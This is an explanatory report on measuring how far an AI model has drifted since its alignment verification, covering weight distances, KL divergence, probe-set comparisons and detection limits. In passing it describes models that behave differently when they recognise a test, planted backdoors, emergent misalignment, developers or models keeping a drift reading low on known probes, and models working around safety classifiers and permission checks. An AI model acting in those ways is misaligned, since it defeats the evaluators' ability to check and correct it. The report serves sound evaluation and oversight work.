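# Measuring how far an AI model has changed since its last alignment verification

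## What an alignment verdict covers and what can change after it

An alignment verdict is a conclusion that an AI model behaves acceptably or has acceptable values. Testers reach it by questioning the model or inspecting its internals. The verdict applies to one version of the model, running in one way, which this report calls the verified version. Developers, customers and users then change the model or how it runs, so the current version may differ from the verified one a little or a lot. Measuring the change since verification means comparing the two versions to work out whether the verdict still applies or somebody has to run the tests again.

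Most of the models in question are large language models, which take in text, compute a probability for every fragment of text (a token) that could come next, pick one and repeat. A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that fix this computation, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, while it processes a particular input, so they vary with the input while the weights stay the same across conversations.

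*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are fixed before evaluation, the model tested is meant to be the model deployed, and the findings hold until the next update, after which there is no guarantee. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's answers, however long, can rule out misbehaviour after a single further training step on harmless data. They also trained language models to fail in this way, which shows that the failure is possible but not how often ordinary training produces it.

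### The verdict as a bounded claim

An alignment verdict, stated precisely, is an upper limit, with some confidence, on how often a model with particular weights and a particular configuration behaves unacceptably on inputs like those tested. The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes behaviour: the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), the tools, the memory, the sampling settings, and whether the model reasons in writing before it answers.

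Passing a finite set of tests can't show that a model's harm rate is zero. Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a test, the same number as in the popular test set AdvBench. If its true harm rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^520, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.57%. Kaur (2026) works through this case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. A model that does harm once in a thousand requests would still pass all 520 trials 59% of the time. Test prompts also tend to come in families of paraphrases, which carry less information than unrelated prompts. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the 520 prompts carry only about as much information as 274 independent ones.

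An alignment verdict has to be a failure rate because models answer differently from one run to the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs of a small Gemma model with the prompts held fixed and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. As Kaur points out, the rate also depends on how the testers elicit harm, how they score it, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. A change in any of these changes the rate even when the weights stay the same. Applying the test result to real use needs a separate argument, because a model could misbehave only on a kind of request that is rare in the test and common in use. A clean test would then put no limit on the failure rate in use.

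*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists five fields that specify what a result covers. These fields work well for describing a real verdict. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for willingness to sabotage safety research, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reports no instance of sabotage.

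| Field | In the institute's verdict | A change that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One pre-release snapshot | Further training, compression |
| Population of cases | Simulated research tasks inside an AI company | New kinds of task or user |
| Conditions | A set-up imitating a coding assistant, with and without reasoning | A new system prompt, tool or setting |
| Outcome | Sabotage of safety research | Concern about some other harm |
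| Period | Before release | A later build under the same name |

Reynolds notes that an unchanged product name does not make one build's result apply to the next. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge gaps within the areas they tested. A model might sabotage research only when it was confident of escaping detection, and the model they tested raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it.

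Developers' own verdicts have the same structure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations with identical weights and different safeguards, and specifies in each section which one Anthropic tested. Some findings are rates. For example, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Other findings depend on the configuration, because the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved the handling of harmful requests.

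For the previous pair, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, found a low level of misaligned behaviour, and inferred a similar level for Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. The inference is probably right, since Fable 5, the general-release version, has stricter safeguards. But it extends a result from one configuration to another, and it would be weaker if Fable 5 had come with new tools or a memory. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that every alignment claim state which deployed configurations its evidence supports.

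### Behaviour, dispositions and values

A verdict may be about what the model did in the tests, its dispositions, or its values, with less evidence for each than for the one before.

Testers observe a model's behaviour and use it to estimate the model's dispositions, which are the stable tendencies behind that behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives as examples refusing dangerous requests, accepting correction or shutdown, and passing up chances to expand one's own access. To estimate a disposition, testers ask about the same thing many times in different words and generalise from the pattern. Kaplan uses six paraphrases per question in two of three test batteries. In this field, drift means a change in dispositions between the verified version of a model and the current one.

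Values are the aims or standards that would explain a model's dispositions and continue to guide it in untested situations. No test measures them directly. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists possible explanations for the same compliant answer: a stable representation of the relevant value, a rule of thumb that responds to signs of a test, a refusal circuit, a shortcut to reward, or strategic deception. An evaluator who concludes that the model has good values has chosen the explanation that seems most likely.

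*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows formally that if two hypotheses about a model's values assign the same probability to every set of results a test could produce, no amount of that test can distinguish them, even if they imply opposite conduct elsewhere. The test can only identify the whole group of hypotheses that would have passed. The problem is most serious when a model can tell tests from real use. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation but diverged on equivalent prompts without the signal.

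Behavioural testing is still useful because it bounds behaviour within the tested range, which may be enough for a customer-service bot with a narrow job. Values matter when the model will meet cases the testers did not foresee or will act with little supervision.

### What changes afterwards

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three layers: the model itself, the system around it, and the surface through which people reach it.

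Changes to the model are changes to its weights. The developer may train it further, on new examples or by rewarding good answers. Other people may *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for their own purpose, such as medical advice. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. For a weight matrix W, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The correction, called an adapter, can be stored as a separate file that an operator loads, swaps or merges into the model.

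Engineers also compress models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which shifts nearly all of them slightly, and distillation trains a new, often smaller model to imitate the old one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also covers merging, editing single facts, unlearning and rollback, and describes how such steps can go wrong. Merging several adapters may invalidate the assumptions under which testers approved each one. A patch that removes a visible behaviour may leave traces that reappear when someone rephrases the question.

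The system layer includes prompts, tools, document retrieval, filters and the routing of requests between models, all of which can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore advises evaluating the complete configuration that will be deployed, including retained memory. At the surface, the chat product and the programming interface may behave differently under the same model name.

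Providers can make such changes without announcing them, and outsiders often cannot tell. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined published enough for an outsider to confirm that the provider serves the same model it evaluated.

Under continual learning, a model's weights would update while it serves users, so there would be no frozen version to test. Harmful changes would also be hard to undo. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, an operator can delete a harmful document from a model's memory, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

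### Three places to measure

An evaluator can look for change in a model's weights, outputs or activations. Comparing weights detects even the smallest change to them, but shows no difference if an operator has only rewritten the system prompt. Outputs are what users see, and they reflect the configuration as well as the weights, but comparing them only reveals changes on the inputs tested. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an output, and they may change before any answer does.

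An evaluator's access determines which parts of a model they can examine. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access allows only questions and answers. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as token probabilities or activations. White-box access opens the whole system and includes the ability to fine-tune it. Outside evaluators of closed models often have only black-box access.

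There are two standard ways to measure the distance between two versions' outputs. Suppose evaluators give both versions the same fixed set of inputs, called a probe set, and one input is a question with three possible answers. The table gives invented probabilities of each answer for a verified version and two possible successors.

| | Refuse | Hedge | Comply | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
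|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified version | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | | |
| Successor A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.089 |
| Successor B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.052 |

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, which for A is (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.10. This matches the rise in the probability of "does not refuse" from 0.10 to 0.20.

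*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) weighs each answer by how much more or less likely it has become. It is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over the answers, where q is an answer's probability in the current version and p is its probability in the verified version. For A that is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.90) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.08) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.02), or −0.094 + 0.022 + 0.161 = 0.089 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The largest term comes from compliance, which was rare and is now five times as likely. If an answer's probability rose from zero, the divergence would be infinite. Swapping p and q changes the result to 0.056 nats.

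Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality), so a small divergence guarantees a small total variation. For A, this upper bound is 0.21 and the actual total variation is 0.10.

### Four demands on a useful measure

*It reads zero when nothing has changed.* Numerical noise makes this difficult. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) ran an unchanged model on the same open-ended chat prompts in different batches, and noise alone changed the substance of 11–21% of its responses. Kaplan therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and checks that the difference is zero.

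*The verdict has a stated resolution.* Kaplan imagines a study in which the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. To tell whether that is a real change, we need to know how much the rate differs between runs of an unchanged model. Kaplan's own test, with a modest number of questions, can detect shifts of a few percentage points, so a half-point rise would be too small for it to detect. A finding of "no change" also needs a figure for the largest change that the test could have missed.

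*A useful measure tracks harm as well as difference.* Successors A and B are at the same total variation distance from the verified version, but A complies with the request five times as often as the verified version, and B complies no more often. KL divergence distinguishes A from B here, but it would also increase for a version that had become safer. The same problem occurs in real updates. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical material, 9.9% of its decisions outside medicine changed, and its accuracy on non-medical decisions rose by 1.1 points. A measure of difference would flag this update, while average accuracy would show a slight improvement and hide the fact that 7.7% of the decisions had flipped between right and wrong.

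*The measure should be hard to keep low while the model's values change.* A reading can stay low without anyone intending it. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on a mix of sound and harmful medical advice. With up to three-quarters of the advice harmful, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on sound advice. Yet its activations shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, and so did its answers when reasoning was switched off. The requirement becomes harder to meet when someone benefits from a low reading. If a threshold decides whether a developer must pay for new tests, the developer has a reason to train the model to stay below it, and a model that recognises the probe set can give its old answers there and different ones elsewhere.

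## Distance between the weights of two versions

An evaluator who has the weights of both versions can subtract one set from the other without running either model. If a weight matrix was W₀ in the verified version and is W₁ in the current one, the update is ΔW = W₁ − W₀. The update to a whole model can contain billions of numbers, which a distance reduces to one.

| Measure | Formula | What raises it |
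|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute values of the entries of ΔW | Any movement, in proportion to its size |
| L2 norm | square root of the sum of the squared entries | Large single movements more than many small ones |
| Relative L2 norm | L2 norm of ΔW / L2 norm of W₀ | Movement that is large for the size of the matrix |
| Spectral norm | largest length of ΔW·x over all inputs x of length 1 | Movement concentrated in one direction |
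| Fisher-weighted L2 | square root of the sum of F × (change)², with a sensitivity F for each weight | Movement in weights that the outputs depend on |
| Rank | number of independent directions in ΔW | Movement spread over many directions |
| Sparsity | share of entries of ΔW that are exactly zero | Weights that did not move |

Two small updates show how the measures differ. Let A be a two-by-two matrix of ones, and let B be the same except for −1 in the bottom right corner. Both have an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2. But A has rank 1 and a spectral norm of 2, while B has rank 2 and a spectral norm of 1.41. On the input (1, 1), A shifts the layer's output by (2, 2) and B shifts it by (2, 0). On the input (1, −1), A leaves the output unchanged and B shifts it by (0, 2).

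The sensitivity F is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in a weight, averaged over some set of inputs. Suppose one weight θ sets the probability of refusal to 1/(1 + e^−θ). Raising θ by 0.5 moves a refusal rate of 50% to 62%, but moves a rate of 99% only to 99.4%. F is about 25 times larger at 50% than at 99%. For small updates, the KL divergence between the two versions is about half the squared Fisher-weighted distance, if F is the full matrix, including interactions between weights. That matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so for large models people usually keep only its diagonal.

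All these measures require white-box access to both versions. The versions must also have the same architecture, so ΔW is undefined for a smaller model distilled from the verified one. The L1 norm, L2 norm and sparsity take one pass over the files, which are about 14 gigabytes per version for a model with seven billion two-byte weights. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the files is enough to check whether the weights changed at all. The spectral norm and rank require some matrix algebra, which still takes little compute compared with training. The Fisher-weighted distance takes more compute because it requires running the model forwards and backwards on a set of inputs. Its value also depends on the choice of inputs.

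Researchers sometimes treat a short distance as reassuring. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a gentler fine-tuning method. They report a mean relative L2 distance of 0.0458 from the original model, against 0.0524 for standard fine-tuning, and take this as a sign that the model forgot less. Its benchmark scores also held up better, but comparing two training methods on one model can't establish that distance predicts forgetting.

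### A long distance with no change in behaviour

A ReLU layer passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. If two successive weight matrices have a ReLU between them, multiplying the first matrix and any bias it has by 10 and dividing the second matrix by 10 leaves the final output unchanged. For example, with one neuron, an input of 3 and weights of 2 and 0.5, the hidden value is 6 and the output is 3. After the rescaling, the weights are 20 and 0.05, the hidden value is 60, and the output is still 3.

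The same holds for every possible input, so any alignment verdict on the first network applies equally to the second. Yet if the two matrices start with equal L2 norms, the relative distance between the networks is √((9² + 0.9²)/2), or 6.4, which is about 120 times the distance that Li and colleagues measured for standard fine-tuning. Llama and Qwen models use gated layers instead of plain ReLU, but the same rescaling works on one of the matrices in those layers.

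Fisher weighting solves only part of the problem. The full Fisher matrix correctly assigns almost no distance to a 1% rescaling, because the effects of the two changes on the output cancel. The diagonal version counts each change separately, so it leaves out this cancellation. Even the full matrix fails for the tenfold rescaling, because it extrapolates from the slopes at the starting point. Those slopes predict that the output will rise by 8.1 times its original value, but the output does not change.

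Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact tenfold rescaling, but many different sets of weights can compute the same function. The distance between two versions' weights can therefore be large even when the function hasn't changed. A large distance is a reason to look further, but it isn't enough to overturn a verdict.

### A short distance with a large change in behaviour

The opposite error is more dangerous. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and random entries of typical size 0.02 has an L2 norm of about 82. Suppose an update of rank 1 and L2 norm 1 is added to it, and the update responds only to one direction u in the incoming activations. The relative distance is 1.2%, and a typical entry moves by about 0.0002.

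For an activation of length 1 that points along u, the original matrix produces an output of length about 1.3, and the update adds a vector of length 1. If the network uses u to represent that a request is harmful, this tiny update could change its response to every harmful request. An update with the same L2 norm spread at random over all the entries would have about 1/64 of the effect on that activation. The two updates have the same L2 norm but different spectral norms. However, the spectral norm cannot show whether the network uses u for anything important.

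Experiments give some evidence that limiting an update's rank does not reliably limit the damage it does. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained four chat models on new documents, sometimes changing all the weights and sometimes using LoRA with a rank of 16. On 5,000 synthetic news passages, LoRA cut the instruction-following score of Qwen-2.5-7B from 80.7 to 75.9, while full fine-tuning cut it to 65.8. On biomedical documents, the two methods did about equal damage, with scores of 74.5 and 75.2. For a newer model, Qwen3-8B, LoRA training on the news passages raised the score from 85.5 to 88.0. The hidden failures that Bakman and colleagues trained into models, and the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause (emergent misalignment), are more serious examples of updates with larger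 effects than their size suggests.

### How well each measure predicts forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new. The most systematic comparison of its possible predictors is *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. They began by comparing supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, trying dozens of settings for each method. As the reinforcement-learning copies improved at the new task, their scores on older tasks barely changed. The supervised copies reached similar performance on the new task but lost old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

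Finding out why required more training runs than were practical with language models, so they built a toy version of the experiment. They trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions solved the task equally well. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve relating forgetting to that measure and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

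| Measure of change | R² in the toy network |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |

These figures are R² values, not correlation coefficients. With a straight-line fit, an R² of 0.34 would mean a correlation of about 0.58. Weight distance therefore gave some information about forgetting, but there was sometimes little forgetting after a large shift, or forgetting after a small one. The comparison did not include the plain or relative L2 norm.

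Shenfeld and colleagues measured forward KL, which averages over the original model's probabilities, on inputs from the new task. The earlier example of refusing, hedging and complying used reverse KL, which averages over the new model's probabilities. The choice matters for alignment because forward KL gives most weight to what the original model usually did. That suits a study of lost abilities, but a harmful answer that was rare and has become common counts for more in reverse KL.

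There is no R² for the rank or sparsity of the weight updates. Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning changes few weights and supervised fine-tuning changes many. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights to bfloat16, a number format with limited precision. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of less than half that amount leaves the weight unchanged. When they trained in a more precise format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared. Every method also produced full-rank updates.

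The best evidence that KL divergence contributes to forgetting, and doesn't just accompany it, comes from an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. They worked out which labels would solve the even-or-odd task perfectly with the smallest possible KL divergence, then trained a network on those labels by supervised fine-tuning. It forgot less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting, so what the network learned to output mattered more than the training algorithm.

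In the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71. The figures for the weight measures come only from the toy network. Forgetting in these experiments meant lower scores on tests of ability, so the 0.96 figure does not show how accurately KL predicts a change in values.

### Two studies that complicate the KL result

Padmanabhan and colleagues checked the relation on two of their models by comparing the KL divergence on the training documents with the loss in instruction following and mathematics.

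| Model and training documents | Correlation with loss in instruction following | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The negative values don't refute the relation, because each correlation is based on only six runs. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight does. The study shows that the relation isn't strong enough to appear reliably in a handful of realistic runs, but it doesn't settle whether the relation exists.

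Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the abilities that declined most were those the models had gained late, in the post-training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Across seven tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Refusal and other safety behaviour also come largely from post-training, so they may be similarly prone to loss, although the study did not test them.

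*CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relation, with less forgetting at higher KL divergence. Its method freezes a model's weights and learns small edits to its activations. Related tasks share an edit, and after learning a new task, the method merges the new edit into the shared one. Across 11 such merges, KL divergence and forgetting had a rank correlation of −0.65.

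Most of this reversal comes from the design. Hossen and colleagues measured KL before merging, then gave the new edit a weight of h/(h + KL), with h set to 0.6 by default. The task with the highest KL, 1.83, therefore received a weight of only 0.25, and the earlier tasks that shared its edit lost nothing. The largest losses, of 2.6 to 5.0 points, followed merges with weights between 0.54 and 0.80. The result is a reason to measure the version that will be deployed, after any merging, but it gives little reason to doubt that KL tracks forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning.

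Hossen and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality to prove a limit on forgetting that depends on which prompts are used to measure the KL. If performance on an old task is a score from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats between the old and new outputs *on that task's own prompts* changes the expected score by at most 0.10. KL on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless the update changes the model's outputs similarly on both sets of prompts, which has to be checked.

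### What the direction of an update reveals

The size of ΔW doesn't show what the update does. *Watch the Weights* (2025) introduces a way to recover some of this information without the training data. A *singular value decomposition* splits ΔW into a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with a strength, an input direction that triggers it and an output direction that it writes. The output directions of the strongest pieces show what the fine-tuning most often adds to the *residual stream*, the running set of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.

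While the model runs, the method compares the activations for each input with these directions and flags any input that matches one of them much more closely than a collection of ordinary prompts did. A second language model can interpret a direction by reading the prompts that match it best. According to the summary in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless ones. The directions also revealed topics that developers had tried to make a model unlearn. An L2 norm could have shown only that these models had been trained further.

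Petrowitsch and colleagues then translated the directions into words. They planted five backdoors in a small Qwen model, training one of them in two ways, and made a second variant of each that behaved like the original model on prompts without the trigger. For each layer, they estimated how a direction would affect the model's final output and listed the words it made more likely. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word naming the planted behaviour appeared among the top ten. This result somewhat overstates how well the method would work in a real audit, because the researchers knew which word to look for and an auditor would have to recognise it in the lists.

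The method still worked on the variants that left little trace in ordinary answers, where comparing outputs and activations failed. But someone who expects an auditor to compare weights can disguise the update, and then those other comparisons work better. A direction also shows what the model learned to respond to, which may be harmless. Control models that were trained on the trigger but always gave normal answers had also learned to detect it.

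### Limiting the weights, the activations or both

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that restricting only the weights or only the activations during fine-tuning is not enough to prevent the damage that small weight changes can do. A layer multiplies its incoming activations h by its weights W. To a first approximation, its result changes by W₀·Δh + ΔW·h₀, where W₀ and h₀ are the original weights and activations, and ΔW and Δh are the changes in them. Keeping the weights fixed removes only the second term. Keeping the activations fixed on a set of test prompts removes the first term for those prompts, but the changed weights can still alter the layer's result on other prompts.

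The argument covers only a single layer. In a whole network given the same input, activations change only if weights in earlier layers change, so a strict enough limit on every weight would also limit the activations. The argument therefore shows that protecting one layer's weights doesn't protect its output, which is a weaker claim than the paper's.

Peng and colleagues tested the claim more directly by fine-tuning four models on harmless tasks (judging sentiment, sorting news and solving arithmetic problems) and measuring the percentage of malicious prompts that drew an unsafe answer. They tested two restrictions on the fine-tuning. One blocked weight changes that would alter a layer's output on a collection of harmful prompts, and the other penalised changes in 100 activation features linked to refusal. The table averages the results over the three tasks.

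| Model | No restriction | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

Each restriction prevented much, but not all, of the damage. Using both worked best on three models, but on Mistral the weight restriction worked better alone. Even with the best combination, models gave unsafe answers to about one in ten malicious prompts, so a developer who used it would still need to test the result. The more successful single restriction also does not limit the size of the update. Training can move the weights any distance in directions that leave the layer's output on those harmful prompts almost unchanged.

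## Comparing answers on a fixed set of probes

Evaluators who can't see the weights can still measure the change in behaviour directly by asking the verified and current versions the same questions.

### The procedure

1. Choose probes that cover the dispositions of concern, and fix them before seeing any answers from the current version.
2. Put every probe to both versions under the same settings, more than once, because answers vary from run to run.
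3. Score every answer by the same rule, usually with another AI model as the judge.
4. Pair the answers by subtracting the verified version's score on each question from the current version's score on that question.
5. Average the differences and put a confidence interval around the average.

Pairing removes the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. Kaplan gets the interval from the spread of 10,000 recalculated average differences, each based on 30 questions drawn at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed. Each draw keeps all six paraphrases of a question together because they aren't independent.

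A poor choice of probes can make one kind of change look like another. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and at first reported a collapse in its ability to recognise prime numbers. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. On 500 composite numbers, the critique found the opposite pattern, with the March snapshot almost always answering "prime" and the June snapshot "composite". The apparent loss of ability was therefore largely a change in the model's default answer.

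Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics used only numbers with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, so most had an obvious factor such as 2 or 3. A probe set of only harmful requests has a similar weakness, because a version that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Adding harmless requests would expose such a version.

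### How small a change the comparison can detect

Kaplan ran the null test, in which any difference is noise, on 40 combinations of model and settings. On questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The noise determines the *minimum detectable drift*, which Kaplan defines as the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the average difference. At the usual 5% level, a measured drift is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true drift of exactly that size would be missed half the time. For the test to detect it 80% of the time, the true drift must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. A standard error of 1.14 points therefore gives a minimum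 detectable drift of 3.2 points.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the detectable drift takes four times as many questions. One of Kaplan's comparisons could detect a drift as small as 10.8 points with 30 questions, so detecting 5 points would take 30 × (10.8/5)², or about 140. Repeating the same questions helps less than adding new ones. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 cuts the detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. By the same formula, unlimited repetition would reduce it only to about 6.6%, because the difference between two models varies from question to question.

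Kaplan reports an *equivalence bound* to show how large a drift the test could have missed. The bound is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. (The interval is 90% because the method tests the upper and lower limits separately, each at the 5% level.) One measured drift was −1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so its bound is 2.9 points. Another was −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, so its bound is 9.2 points. Neither drift is significant, but only the first result rules out a drop of 5 points.

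Before they see the results, evaluators should decide how much drift they will tolerate. Kaplan's earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), declares two versions equivalent only if the interval lies within 0.3 points on a rating scale. In the drift study, Kaplan calculated the bounds and set the 5-point reference range after the experiments.

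Some failures are so rare that neither version produces any. The earlier calculation for 520 clean trials generalizes to n independent trials without a failure, after which the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The limit is about 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

The failure rate may have changed even if neither version fails a trial. If it has risen 90-fold since verification, from 0.01% to 0.9%, the current version still has about a 7% chance of passing all 300 trials. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% failure rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Correlation between paraphrases can triple the variance, which would raise the requirement to about 12,000.

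### Drift of known strength

To check that the method detects real drift, Kaplan induced drift in two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions with answers, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones.

Three batteries of questions measured the effect. The self-interest battery tests whether a model declines resources or powers that its task doesn't need, and the oversight battery tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Both have 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. The third battery has 35 unparaphrased harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The table gives the minimum detectable drift, in percentage points, for three of the comparisons.

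| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful advice against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 0% harmful advice against unmodified | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: 0% harmful advice against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The self-interest test was most precise for Qwen with reasoning on because the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, which left little variation. The harmful-request battery, which most resembles ordinary safety tests, could miss a 10-point drop in the refusal rate.

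The next table shows how the answers changed as the harmful share grew. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers on the self-interest battery, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. The last two rows give the percentage of harmful answers to 240 new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Qwen with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
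| Drift, Qwen with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Drift, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At a harmful share of 75%, the drift was within the noise with reasoning on but 30 points with reasoning off. An evaluator who tested only the default configuration, with reasoning on, would have passed a model that became much worse when an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

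Kaplan also measured how far Qwen's activations had moved along directions associated with particular traits. The reading for power-seeking reached 20% of its full shift at a harmful share of 25%, 49% at 50% and 71% at 75%, closely following the answers given without reasoning. However, training on correct advice alone had already moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the answers on self-interest less aligned, so the reading could detect that training had changed the model but was not good at showing whether the change was harmful.

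Comparing each copy with one trained on correct advice isolates the effect of the harmful content. An evaluator also needs to compare each copy with the verified version to tell whether the earlier verification still holds. Training on correct advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off, and Kaplan's main comparison leaves out that loss.

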